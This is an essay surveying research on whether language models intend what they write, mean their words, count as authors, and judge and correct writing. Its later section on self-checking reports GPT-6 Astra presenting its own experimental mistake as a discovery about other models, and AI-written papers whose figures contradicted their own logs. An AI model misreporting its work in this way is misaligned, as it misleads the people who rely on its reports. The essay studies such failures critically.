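Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention in a way that depends less on anybody's sense of what explains behaviour well. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow without water, she would stop, so she intends their growth. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still burn down the garage if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

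Suppose a model replaces the caged bird with the knocking pipe. This makes the image fresh and also makes the sentence four words longer. Suppose the model values a fresh image at 2 and nothing else, and making a change costs it 1, because any change might introduce a mistake. The condition for intending an outcome is then

value of revising ≤ value of leaving the sentence alone, with that outcome guaranteed

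Revising is worth 2 − 1 = 1, and leaving the sentence alone is normally worth 0. If a fresh image were guaranteed anyway, leaving the sentence alone would be worth 2, which is at least as good as revising, so the model intended the fresh image. If only the four extra words were guaranteed, leaving the sentence alone would still be worth 0, which is worse than revising, so the extra length was a side effect.

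An agent may also act for several reasons, none of which would be enough by itself. Suppose the model also values an image that suits the cold house, again at 2. Revising is now worth 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. Leaving the sentence alone would be worth only 2 if one of the two benefits were guaranteed, but 4 if both were. Ward and colleagues therefore look for a set of outcomes that meets the condition when no smaller set does. Here the set contains freshness and fit, so the model intended both. The four extra words are left out because adding them to the set would change nothing.

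The full definition averages these values over everything that might happen, and it counts outcomes only in circumstances where the agent's choice made a difference. For example, if a reader who has never opened a book would find any image fresh, the model did not intentionally produce a fresh image for that reader. The calculation also uses the agent's own beliefs about the world. If a man on his way to kill his uncle runs over a pedestrian without realising it is his uncle, he did not intend to kill him by running him over.

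Nobody can look up what a language model values, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version of their definition of intention. Researchers guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent changes what it does. Ward and colleagues prove that this test gives the same answer as the original definition for an agent that makes the best choice in every changed situation and switches only when the new choice is strictly better. Language models are at best close to being such an agent.

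The method has been tried on GPT-4. When told to get a user to say "banana" once, the model hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana but continued if the user had mentioned an apple, so it was not reacting to just any fruit. In another conversation, a user with symptoms of a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the prompt added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural test, it had intended its first answer to get the user to seek help.

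The same method would work on the caged bird. Researchers could ask a model to revise a story and tell it that an editor will replace every worn image before printing. In a control condition, they would tell it that the editor will correct every comma. If the model leaves the caged bird alone in the first case and replaces it in the second, this is evidence that it intended to get rid of the worn image. If it replaces the image both times, the result is ambiguous, because the model may have no aim of removing worn images as such, or the extra edit may simply take no effort.

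A related experiment might test whether a model intends to avoid worn images or only images that its graders mark down, since the two standards agree in training. Ward and colleagues discuss a game-playing program trained on levels in which a coin always lay at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the program still ran to the far right, so it had not intended to get the coin. A program trained with coins in many places did change its route. Similarly, researchers could assure a model that its graders will approve of a story whatever images it contains. A model that intended only to please them would then have no reason to revise.

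One of GPT-4's results shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." The definition, applied mechanically, implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised the instructions until the user named them, or that the new wording changed its goals. A sentence about an editor could have similar side effects, so researchers would need to give the guarantee in several ways.

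The behavioural version is also very broad, as Ward and colleagues acknowledge. A thermostat might count as intending a warm room, because it turns off the heating if the sun warms the room. They reply that the definition suits a system better the more the system behaves like a rational agent. Anscombe would not accept that, since a thermostat has no practical knowledge of what it is doing. The definition is closest to Davidson's account, because it identifies the reasons for an action. It also includes one of Bratman's requirements, that agents who intend an end intend the steps towards it. When Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey". But the definition doesn't require that an intention persist.

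### The argument that models cannot act

Some philosophers think these results can't show intention, because a language model is the wrong kind of thing to have one. They draw on J. L. Austin's idea that to speak is to do something, such as promise, warn or criticise. Acting requires an intention, and an intention requires a goal of one's own. A model, they argue, has no such goals because it only maps inputs to outputs. It therefore can't act, and so can't speak, which means it isn't criticising anything when it writes "that image is worn".

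This argument sometimes comes with a test. If a police officer writes down the wrong number plate, she may have misread it or she may be cheating the driver. A mere machine can only work or malfunction, so it makes no sense to say that it is cheating.

Writing suits this test unusually well. A model that produces the caged bird may have failed to write well, or it may be writing badly on purpose for the lover's letter. Observers can distinguish these cases by asking for another version without the bad writer and by checking whether the bad writing is confined to the letter. So a model's bad writing can be more than a malfunction. Defenders of the argument will answer that the purpose was the user's, and that only a creature that maintains its own existence can have purposes.

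This answer makes the argument depend on where a goal comes from. The ghostwriter again seems to be a counterexample, since her client supplied the goal. She did take the job for reasons of her own, such as paying her rent, and a model has no obvious equivalent. But people explain her choice of words by what she is trying to do in the book, and rarely by her need to pay rent. A model's lack of further goals may show that it has no stake in its work, as Haugeland complained, but it doesn't show that the model intends nothing by its sentences. The claim that a model can't have goals because it only maps inputs to outputs resembles the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner identified.

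In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Tim Bayne propose a compromise. They find the objections to treating chatbots' outputs as assertions weighty, but also see reasons to take the idea seriously. They look at how assertion develops and argue for a category of "proto-assertion", in which they place chatbots. This resembles Sellars's middle case between following a rule and merely conforming to it. On this view, a model's remark "that image is worn" could be something like criticism even before anyone has decided whether the model can be fully committed to it.

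### The argument that models' words mean nothing

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that what words mean depends on the speaker's intentions. Suppose someone says that a bat is stuck in the window because she thinks she sees the animal, but everybody else can see that it is a cricket bat. What she said still seems false, although the others naturally take her to mean the cricket bat. So her own intention determines what "bat" meant. Hattangadi and Schoubye extend this to all language, because any string of letters could have meant something else.

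The word "pipe" has the same problem, since it could mean plumbing, something to smoke or a musical instrument. A reader of "her heart knocked like a pipe in a cold house" will think of plumbing. But on this argument, the reader's interpretation can't make that the correct meaning, and nothing else does if the model had no intention.

Hattangadi and Schoubye require only an implicit intention, which they describe as a connection between an internal representation and behaviour. When a speaker says "bat" and means the animal, her thought about the animal counts as her intention because it explains why she said the word. She doesn't have to think about her own meaning in words, a requirement that would exclude most human speakers. They give several reasons why a model lacks even an implicit intention. It splits text into tokens that often don't match meaningful units. It gives "bat" the same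 list of numbers whichever meaning is relevant. It is trained to predict tokens, and its random choices can lead it to contradict itself.

The claim about "bat" holds only at the start of processing. Once attention has brought in the earlier text, "bat" can lead to different activations after a passage about caves than after one about cricket. If one of these activation patterns represents the animal and helps cause the next words, it seems to fit Hattangadi and Schoubye's own description of an implicit intention. The main question is whether a pattern does represent the animal, and we can't answer it from how a model stores its tokens.

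"Pipe" would be a useful test case because the words that clarify its meaning, "in a cold house", come after it. When the model writes "pipe", only the earlier text and the model's activations could show which kind of pipe it has in mind. Researchers could look for a pattern in those activations associated with plumbing and replace it with one associated with tobacco. If the sentence then continued "in an old man's hand", the pattern would be serving part of the function that Hattangadi and Schoubye assign to an intention.

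Random choice is a better objection, but a limited one. The objection is that when a person chooses between wordings, all the options express what she wants to say, whereas a model may draw a token that leads to a different claim. This counts against a model if a different draw would have led it to write "the image is fresh", but not if the draw would only have changed its wording to "worn", "tired" or "stale". Running the same request many times would show how often each happens.

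### Whose intention a model represents

The intentions inside a model may belong to the likely author of the text rather than to the model itself. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that a model learns to infer what this author believes, wants and intends, because this helps it predict how the text continues. For example, someone who has just written that rutabagas are sentient will probably make other unusual claims. The model's representation of the author then affects what it writes next, as an author's own intention would.

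Andreas built a toy example, an imaginary encyclopedia with three kinds of contributor. Some believe one set of facts, some believe another, and some believe everything in both, contradictions included. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 short articles without telling it who wrote which. The articles it generated were as varied as the encyclopedia's, with 31% fitting the first kind of contributor, 33% the second, and 36% only the third. A simple program could identify an article's kind of contributor with 98% accuracy from the network's activations partway through the article. When Andreas started the network with activations typical of the first kind, 89% of what it generated fitted that kind.

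In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The value of one of its artificial neurons came to predict whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, and fixing that value at one extreme or the other made the network write praise or complaints. The network is tiny by the standards of late 2026, but the experiment changed its internal state and observed the effect on the text, which is the sort of evidence needed on Davidson's account.

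Andreas denies that the encyclopedia network as a whole intends to communicate. The network doesn't express a consistent set of beliefs across articles. So any intention would have to belong to a simulated author, who doesn't exist. One could say that this intention is no more real than Hamlet's intention to avenge his father.

The comparison with Hamlet is only partly right. An actor who plays him doesn't intend to kill anyone, but she does intend to say the lines. A detective who works out a murderer's plan also represents an intention without having it, because the plan doesn't direct what she does. In Andreas's experiments, the represented intention does direct what the network does. Simulating an author also produces real sentences, whereas nobody dies in a simulated murder.

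It therefore matters what the intention is about. When Radford's network praises a pair of trousers, its internal state may well count as something like an intention to write a favourable review. But it can't be an intention to share an experience of the trousers, because the network never had such an experience. Similarly, a model could intend a sentence to be fresh without intending to tell anyone about a cold house it remembers.

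The love letter by the bad writer has at least two authors. The lover thinks the caged bird is beautiful, and the novelist who invented him wants readers to see that it isn't. A model that represents only the lover will write badly outside the letter too, but if it represents both, the novelist's purpose should confine the bad writing to the letter. It would then be more natural to attribute the novelist's purpose to the model than the lover's, because the novelist's purpose organises the whole text and the lover's governs only the letter.

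Preference training may also make the question easier to answer, because it encourages a model to write as one helpful assistant in most conversations. If the assistant's aims stay the same across many prompts, calling it just another simulated author explains less. If its aims change whenever a user describes a different writer, any intentions belong at most to the author the model is representing at the time, and they end with the conversation.

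### Authorship

Disputes about art raise the same issues, because many philosophers think a work's author must have intended it. In *Creating Art with AI*, the philosopher of art Claire Anscomb argues that AI systems can't be artistically creative. On this view, a creative agent has to use know-how to make something new and valuable, and has to evaluate the work as it develops, because nobody making something new can know exactly how it will turn out. Anscomb thinks AI systems can't yet do either, because without beliefs and intentions they have no reasons of their own and only follow other people's.

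Anscomb's main example is AICAN, an image generator trained on 80,000 pictures from five centuries of Western art. One part produces images, and another judges whether they look like art and whether they fit a known style. The system favours images that pass as art but are hard to classify. People took its images for human work 75% of the time, compared with 85% for a set of abstract expressionist paintings. Anscomb accepts that the system deserves some credit for the results but denies that it was creative, because its developers decided what it should aim for.

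That is a convincing description of AICAN, whose standard of success was fixed before it made its first picture. It is less convincing for a language model, which can work towards a standard that a user has just explained, such as writing badly the way a particular lover would. The user still supplies the aim, but the model has to work out what would satisfy it and judge each attempt. Anscomb also ties know-how to intention more closely than Ryle did. For Ryle, an agent's readiness to detect and correct its mistakes would be evidence of skill even if nobody had settled whether it had intentions. Anscomb's claim about exercising know-how is more plausible, since a sleeping novelist has know-how but creates nothing.

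According to PhilPeople, *Artificial Artists and their Intentions*, which Williams wrote with five colleagues, distinguishes three kinds of intention that philosophers have considered necessary for making art, and points to evidence that each may arise in at least some generative models. It concludes that if anything prevents models from being authors, it is unlikely to be a lack of intentions. This doesn't establish that any model is an author. Different models might also have different kinds of intention, while authorship may require all three in the same model.

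Authorship is harder to assign when the work is divided. Anscomb notes that humans usually choose the pictures an image generator learns from and then select the best of what it produces. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu's editing system used one model to write and another to choose. If the knocking pipe came from such a system, the first model may have written it without preferring it to the other versions, and the second then chose a version it could not have written. A novelist who drafts 20 images for a sentence and keeps one does both jobs, and her intention for the sentence guides both.

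## Tests of how models judge and correct writing

A novelist who drafts 20 images and keeps one has to tell a good image from a passable one, and to notice if the one she kept doesn't work. Ryle counted readiness to detect and correct lapses as part of skill. Researchers can test a language model for both abilities by giving it two passages to compare, or by planting an error in its text and seeing whether the model fixes it. Most of the controlled experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how the leading models of late 2026 would perform. The experiments are more useful for finding out how judging, writing and correcting are related.

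### Choosing the better of two passages

A judge can often pick the better of two answers without taste, because the other contains a mistake. Reward models reach 95% accuracy on RewardBench, a common test that emphasises safety, facts and following instructions. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a test that removes such clues.

The prompts covered 51 kinds of writing, from poems and plays to apology letters and slogans. Twenty models, including Claude 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each wrote five responses to every prompt. A filter removed about 15% of the responses for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the prompt. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3. Competent but predictable writing got a 2, and writing original enough to publish got a 3. Two responses became a pair if at least two of three annotators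 agreed on which was better, their scores differed by at least one point, and there was no obvious confounding factor, such as a large difference in length. This produced 1,200 pairs in English and 600 in Chinese.

In the English pairs, the median score was 3 for the preferred response and 2 for the other. That is close to the difference between "her heart knocked like a pipe in a cold house" and "her heart was a caged bird", which is also correct English but predictable.

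Fourteen general-purpose models judged the pairs on creativity, style and emotional effect. They agreed with the annotators 53.9% of the time on average, compared with 50% for random guessing. Seven reward models averaged 58.2%. The best general-purpose model, ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro, scored 68.7% on the English pairs, while OpenAI's o3, set to reason at length, scored 48.1%.

The average for the reward models may be slightly off. One of them, Nvidia's AceMath, was built for mathematics, and its English scores are identical to those of a much larger model in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying mistake. Ying and colleagues also emphasise that reward models which write out their reasoning before scoring reach 81.8%, but that is one model's score in English. The three models of this type average about 65% across both languages, and one does little better than guessing. Still,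 the 81.8% model has only 7 billion parameters, so even a small network can learn to detect much of what these annotators valued.

The worst scores, on English plays and scripts, may be the most informative. Thirteen of the 14 general judges did worse than guessing, and three of them picked the annotators' favourite only 17.4% of the time. The percentages imply that there were only about 23 such pairs, so no single score is reliable, but judges that were guessing would not nearly all err in the same direction. A judge that is wrong 83% of the time has detected some difference between the scripts, since reversing its verdicts would give the right answer 83% of the time, but it favours what the annotators marked down. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the annotators on 80% of the English poems and 34.8% of the scripts, which looks more like a habit that suits poems but not scripts than like skilled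 judgment.

Agreement with these annotators is an imperfect measure of judgment. Only four people annotated the English pairs, and a pair could be accepted even if one in three annotators disagreed, so even a person with excellent taste wouldn't score 100%. Trained readers and general readers also disagree about AI writing, so a model that does badly by these annotators' standard might do better by other readers'.

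Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Doubao 1.5 Pro wrote responses and also judged the pairs. If they wrote some of the responses that the annotators thought good enough to publish, they could produce good passages without reliably recognising them. Similarly, Ryle's drunken chess player made a lucky move that he would not have applauded if another player had made it.

### A preference for stories that models wrote

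Language models that judge writing may also share a taste that people don't have. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) had human readers and a judge model rate 100 short stories by people and 100 by five language models. The raters weren't told who had written the stories, and they scored them on 11 qualities, including originality, surprise and value.

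The readers rated the two groups of stories similarly. On a five-point scale, they gave the human stories an average of 3.16 for creativity and the AI stories 3.27, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI stories had a clear advantage only in authenticity and elaboration. The judge model rated the AI stories higher on all 11 qualities, and gave every AI story full marks on six of them, including creativity and originality.

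A judge that gives every draft full marks can't help a writer choose which of 20 drafts to keep. The judge in the study did distinguish among the human stories, but often not as readers did. Tutone and colleagues compared its ratings with the readers' using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two judges put the stories in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Readers' creativity ratings were most closely related to qualities such as novelty, originality and surprise, while the judge's were most closely related to elaboration and unrelated to its own surprise ratings.

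The judge therefore seems to have given high creativity scores for detail, which a trained routine could easily do. But this was one judge using one scale, and a model that gives full marks too freely might still be able to pick the better of two stories.

Judges may favour text that is easy for them to predict. In the same experiment, the more predictable a story's words were to the judge, the higher it tended to rate the story on all 11 qualities, including surprise. Nik Khah and Bahreini looked for the origin of this preference in training. Training narrows a model's writing towards familiar phrases, and they suspected that it might also teach the model to reward those phrases in other writers' work. They followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from pretraining through fine-tuning and preference training. At each stage, the models wrote very short stories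 and judged stories by the other family.

The writing became more predictable after training. Measured with a model from the other family, the trained OLMo-2 models' stories were 7.0% to 9.2% less surprising per token than the untrained version's, and the trained Zephyr models' stories were 24% to 25% less surprising.

The models' judging hardly changed with training. Each judge compared 200 pairs of stories, and Nik Khah and Bahreini estimated how its choice varied with the difference in surprise, allowing for length. When asked which story was better, the OLMo-2 model before fine-tuning was 5.7 percentage points more likely to pick a story for each nat per token by which it was less surprising than the other. The pairs differed by 0.40 nats per token on average, so this model favoured the more predictable story by about 2.3 points (0.40 × 5.7). After all its training, it did so by about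 2.8 points. Zephyr's preference moved slightly the other way. The estimates are rough because there were only ten writing prompts, and a shift of about 5 points on the pairs that differed most is still possible.

Training can change how a model writes without changing its taste to match, at least in small models. This counts against the idea that these judges simply reward whatever they were trained to write. It doesn't explain the judge's behavior in Tutone and colleagues' experiment or show that the small judges had good taste.

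Other results from the same experiment suggest that they didn't. Nik Khah and Bahreini checked whether each judge could tell a story from the same words in random order. When asked which was "better", every judge chose the story at least 88% of the time. When asked which was "more creative", the two untrained models still chose the story, but all five trained judges failed. One version of Zephyr preferred the scrambled words 87% of the time, and the other trained judges mostly gave the same answer, first or second, regardless of the order of the texts. The trained judges lost the ability when the wording of the question changed, much as GPT-4 did with "sphere" and "cube" in Yildirim and Paul's test.

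The judges were also bad at noticing when a story answered a different prompt. Even when asked which story was "better", they preferred the relevant one only 50% to 70% of the time. A judge with that weakness would have trouble telling that the caged bird belongs in a love letter by a character who writes badly, because that depends on the letter's purpose.

A preference for predictable stories isn't always a fault, however. In a follow-up, Nik Khah and Bahreini made Zephyr's stories less predictable by choosing words more randomly. They rated four pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the ordinary one every time. In one of the altered stories, a map shows a river that has not existed for centuries, but a character asks how the river can be missing from the map. A judge may reject this story for its incoherence rather than its originality. To find out whether a judge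 penalizes originality itself, researchers would need unpredictable stories that people agree are good.

### Whether judges favour their own writing

Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to rate its own text higher than independent quality ratings warrant. If models have this tendency, they may be recognising their own work, or they may just prefer the kind of text they tend to write.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) summarises a dispute over why language models favour their own writing. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested three models on summaries and linked their self-preference to an ability to recognise their own text. The same year, Wataoka and colleagues offered a simpler explanation, after finding that models acting as judges give higher scores to text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. A model's own text is usually easy for it to predict,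 so it could favour that text without recognising it.

There is also a problem of measurement. Suppose that models A and B each write descriptions of products, and that each then chooses between a model's description and one by a person. These invented figures show how often they choose the model's:

| | Model A choosing | Model B choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions by model A | 80% | 75% |
| Descriptions by model B | 60% | 65% |

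Model A's apparent 20-point preference for its own descriptions probably arises because models in general tend to choose them, since model B also chooses A's descriptions more often than its own. To allow for this, the own-model premium is calculated as the average of the two cells in which a model judges its own text (72.5%) minus the average of the other two (67.5%), which gives 5 points.

Żatuchin applied this method to a 2025 experiment by Laurito and colleagues, in which five models wrote and judged descriptions of products, research papers and films. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B, all from 2024 or earlier. The premium was 1.3 points for products, −1.0 for papers and 5.4 for films. Across all three it was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so the true premium could be zero. The test had a 97% chance of detecting a premium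 of 5 points.

The models' shared preference was far larger. Each model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones at least 77% of the time, while human judges did so 36% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and so has a commercial interest in whether models share the same taste, but the counts are public, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

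A simple habit, such as choosing between texts by their order, can also look like a preference about authorship. When Llama 3.1 70B compared product descriptions, the order of the two texts determined its choice in 72% of the comparisons that included its own descriptions, against 26% of the others. This made it appear to disfavour its own descriptions by nearly 20 points compared with those of other models. In the comparisons where order made no difference, it favoured its own by about 2 points.

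The own-model premium compares judges with one another rather than with an independent measure of quality, so it differs somewhat from self-preference. If all five models overrated each other's bad writing as much as their own, the premium would be zero. Other researchers have compared judges with outside standards. According to Żatuchin's summary, one group found in 2025 that when strong judges favour their own answers to questions with checkable solutions, it is mostly because those answers are right. Another found that rewriting both answers in one style reduces self-preference by a third to a half. Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 20 judges pairs of texts of equal quality, and eight favoured their own text while nine favoured the other. Roytburg and colleagues (2026) concluded that only about half of previously reported cases of self-preference survive a stricter statistical test.

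These results make it unlikely that the models tested generally prefer their own text, though some individual models may. Being told who wrote a text also seems to affect how judges score it. Żatuchin reports that Chae and colleagues (2026) found that labelling a text as the judge's own changed the text's score. This could be a habit learned from how people write about their own work, and it doesn't require the judge to recognise its own writing.

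According to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, researchers retested 50 published findings about language models' behaviour on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the behaviours had mostly disappeared, but models' tendency to favour their own texts over those of people and other models had grown stronger. The researchers reused the prompts that had originally revealed each behaviour. If those prompts didn't control for the quality of the texts, part of the increase may reflect that newer models write better than the people and models they are compared with.

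That explanation doesn't fit a finding by the research group Epoch AI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch reported that models preferred their own output to better human work. The judge was wrong about quality, but possibly because it shared the general taste for model-written text, not because the work was its own. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to add work of the same standard by another model and see whether the judge overrated that too.

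The business news site Inc. Russia reports that a team at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine models 15 open scientific problems and used one of them, GPT-6 Astra, to judge the resulting papers, including its own. GPT-6 Astra's papers did best, with 11 of its 15 free of violations of scientific integrity, compared with six for GPT-5.6 Sol and four for Claude Opus 5.5. Human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality in about two thirds of cases. GPT-6 Astra may have written the best papers, but the result would be more credible if the judge had not been one of the models tested.

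### Correcting an error in the model's own turn

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether language models leave errors uncorrected because they can't recognize them or because they don't check for them. It places the same error either in a user's message or in the model's turn, the part of a conversation where the model's replies go. To put the error in the model's turn, it uses a prefill, which is text that someone else inserts as if the model had written it. The model then continues from the end of the prefill.

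In Tsui's simplest example, the planted text gives 3 as the answer to 1 + 1. When this text was in the user's message, the model replied that the answer was 2, but when it was in the model's own turn, the model stopped without correcting the mistake.

Tsui calls the difference a blind spot and measures it as

blind spot = 1 − (success with the error in the model's turn / success with the error in the user's message)

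where success means reaching the right answer in the end. On school mathematics problems, for instance, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 97.4% of the time when the error was the user's and 65.5% when it was in the model's own turn. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 0.655/0.974, or about 33%. A model that did equally well in both cases would have a blind spot of zero, and one that never corrected its own turn would have a blind spot of 100%.

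Tsui's test had 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school problems and 448 harder problems with errors that language models had actually made. Across 14 open models that don't write out reasoning before they answer, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. It was about as large when Tsui gave four of the models logic puzzles and asked them to keep track of shuffled objects.

Then Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn. This reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without further training. On the school problems, the models' success rate rose from 18% to 80%, close to the 88% they achieved when the error was in the user's turn. Adding "But" or "However" also helped, though less.

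The models evidently could correct these errors, but mostly didn't until something prompted them to. In Ryle's terms, they had the ability but lacked the readiness, like a proofreader who catches errors in other people's work but rarely rereads her own. "Wait" may work because people who write it after an answer tend to go on to find a fault in the answer, so a model that predicts text will tend to do the same. That makes the correction look like a routine with a trigger, even if carrying it out takes mathematical ability.

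Training seems to explain why the trigger was missing. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in datasets used for fine-tuning. The typical example in ordinary datasets had none, because people who write example answers leave out their false starts. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example had between 30 and 170. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these datasets reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. More than 98% of the examples were not about mathematics, although the test was. This transfer between subjects is some evidence against a narrowly drilled response, but a general habit of doubting what one has just written would transfer just as well.

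Tsui also examined two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and found that their activations differed consistently depending on whether an error was in the user's message or in the model's own turn. Tsui then used this difference for steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to a model's activations to see how its behaviour changes. Shifting Llama's activations towards the pattern for a user's error raised its success on school problems from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size left it at 1.9%. So the way the model represented whose turn it was contributed to the failure. "Wait" barely changed this pattern, so it must work in some other way.

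A model has to write something after an error in the user's message because it is starting a new turn, but after an error in its own turn it can naturally stop, since the text already looks like a finished answer. Failing to correct its own errors therefore doesn't show that a model is reluctant to criticise itself. Tsui accepts that the design can't separate whose text it is from where it appears, and limits the conclusion to the roles in the conversation. A test could separate them better by putting the error in one of the model's earlier turns and having the user make a neutral remark, so that the model has to write again.

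The planted errors weren't the model's own, either. Tsui also tested small models on mistakes they had made and left uncorrected. When those mistakes appeared in a user's message, the models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. They may not have understood the rest well enough to fix them. The 64.5% figure therefore measures how much a model's response depends on where an error appears, not how often models overlook mistakes in ordinary use.

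### Models that check as they go

Models that write out their reasoning had little or no blind spot. Alibaba's Qwen3 models give the clearest comparison, because the same weights can run with or without reasoning. When the error was in its own turn, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer 11.7% of the time without reasoning, 84.3% with reasoning, and 86.8% without reasoning but with "Wait" added. So a setting or a single word changed how readily this model corrected itself, though its knowledge stayed the same.

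This is better evidence of skill than the results for the other models, since nobody had to point out that something might be wrong. It could still be a habit that doesn't depend on noticing an error. QwQ-32B, another Alibaba model, most often began its continuation with "Wait" when the planted error was in a mathematics problem, and did so 77% of the time on the harder ones. Every problem in the test contained an error, so doubting everything it read would not lower a model's score. A skilled writer also knows when to leave a sentence alone. Researchers could mix correct answers with the wrong ones and see whether the model still writes "Wait", and whether it then makes the correct answers wrong.

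More recent models check their own work, but not always well. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models some of Epoch AI's regular tasks and graded the results as they would an employee's. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It noticed the missing answers but reported them as an important discovery about the models it was testing. Correcting a mistake requires working out who made it, as well as noticing that something is odd. Epoch's report the following month found that models relied on their first attempts.

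The scientific papers in the Carnegie Mellon test had similar faults. Inc. Russia lists weak self-checking and recording problems instead of solving them among the most common. Some papers gave figures that contradicted the model's own logs. Recording a problem without solving it is like writing "that image is worn" and then leaving the caged bird in the story. A model that writes this can detect the fault, or has at least learned to make such remarks, but Ryle would want to see it fix the fault before crediting it with know-how.

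According to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*, 936 AI agents spent 12 weeks doing research and exchanging messages about it. They routinely corrected their own early claims in public, and one withdrew its main result as soon as it found the mistake, saying that the correction should not wait until the end. They also overlooked errors in their experiment code, and running the code exposed flaws that reviewers who read only the text had missed.

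This suggests that models correct themselves more reliably when something outside the text shows them that they are wrong. However, it was not a controlled test, and agents could have picked up the practice of announcing corrections from one another. Programmers can find errors by running their code, but a novelist has only her own judgment until somebody reads the page.

### From wrong answers to weak sentences

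A model that reliably corrects arithmetic may not notice a clichéd image, which isn't a mistake in the way that 1 + 1 = 3 is. The studies closest to prose revision test only parts of the task. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu's editing system relied on a separate scoring model to choose among its edits. Żatuchin mentions a 2026 experiment by Guey and Bougault on revising text to satisfy instructions, in which a computer program decided whether a revision was valid. A program can check whether a text follows an instruction about its length, for example, but not whether a sentence is good. Guey and Bougault found no self-preference in four families of models, though they could have missed an effect smaller than 13 points.

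Tsui's method would adapt well to prose. Researchers could take 100 short, unfinished stories that each contain a clichéd image, and place each story once in a user's message and once in the model's own turn. Both times, they would ask the model to complete the story and change anything that needs changing. If the model replaced the image in 60 of the stories in the user's messages and 30 of those in its own turn, its blind spot would be 1 − 30/60, or 50%. Readers who didn't know which version was the original would have to confirm that the replacements were better.

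The test would also need passages where the image should stay, such as the letter by the lover who writes badly. If adding "Wait" leads the model to cut the caged bird everywhere, including from the letter, the word has set off a habit. If the model reconsiders the letter and keeps the bird, it has used the pause to judge the sentence, as a skilled editor does.

Such a test would help answer the more general question of how far models' writing depends on their judgment. Most people can judge writing better than they can write. The models that judged WritingPreferenceBench may write better than they judge, if they wrote some of the passages that they failed to recognise as better. Training also changed the writing of OLMo-2 and Zephyr far more than their judging, and Tsui's models could correct an error in one place and ignore it in another. Writing, judging and correcting seem to be only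 loosely connected in these models.

For Ryle, this would count against calling the writing skilled. If a model writes the image of the knocking pipe but can't tell that it is fresher than the caged bird when comparing the two, it is hard to believe that a preference for fresh images guided the sentence. One could reply that a model might have a standard that shapes its prose but has little influence on which of two passages it calls better, just as cricket batsmen hit the ball despite being wrong about where they look.

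Researchers could test this reply by having a model write the same scene 50 times, noting which kinds of image it uses, and then asking it to judge pairs of images from scenes by other writers. If it tends to prefer the kinds it uses itself, a single standard may guide both its writing and its judging, even if human readers disagree with that standard. If its judgments are unrelated to the kinds of image it uses, it can't use whatever makes its own sentences good to recognise bad ones.

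## Whether models plan the words they are heading for

Suppose a model writes "her heart knocked like a pipe in a cold house". It may have chosen "knocked" because it was already planning to compare the heart to a pipe, or because hearts knock, and only afterwards found something else that knocks. The sentence is the same either way, but the difference matters because, on Bratman's account, an intention has to constrain the steps taken to fulfil it. A writer who intends to use the pipe chooses earlier words that lead to it. If the model selects each word only when it is due, it is hard to say that it intended the image.

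Researchers call this second way of writing improvisation. To distinguish it from planning, they have to look inside a model while it writes. Rhyme is a convenient test because the first line of a couplet fixes the sound the second should end on, several words before the model writes that ending.

### The carrot and the rabbit

In 2025, a team at Anthropic gave one of the company's older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, the heading "A rhyming couplet" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

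A model's raw activations are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things. The team therefore trained a second network, called a transcoder, which redescribes the activations as features. Ideally, each feature responds to one thing, such as rabbits or a particular rhyme. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active.

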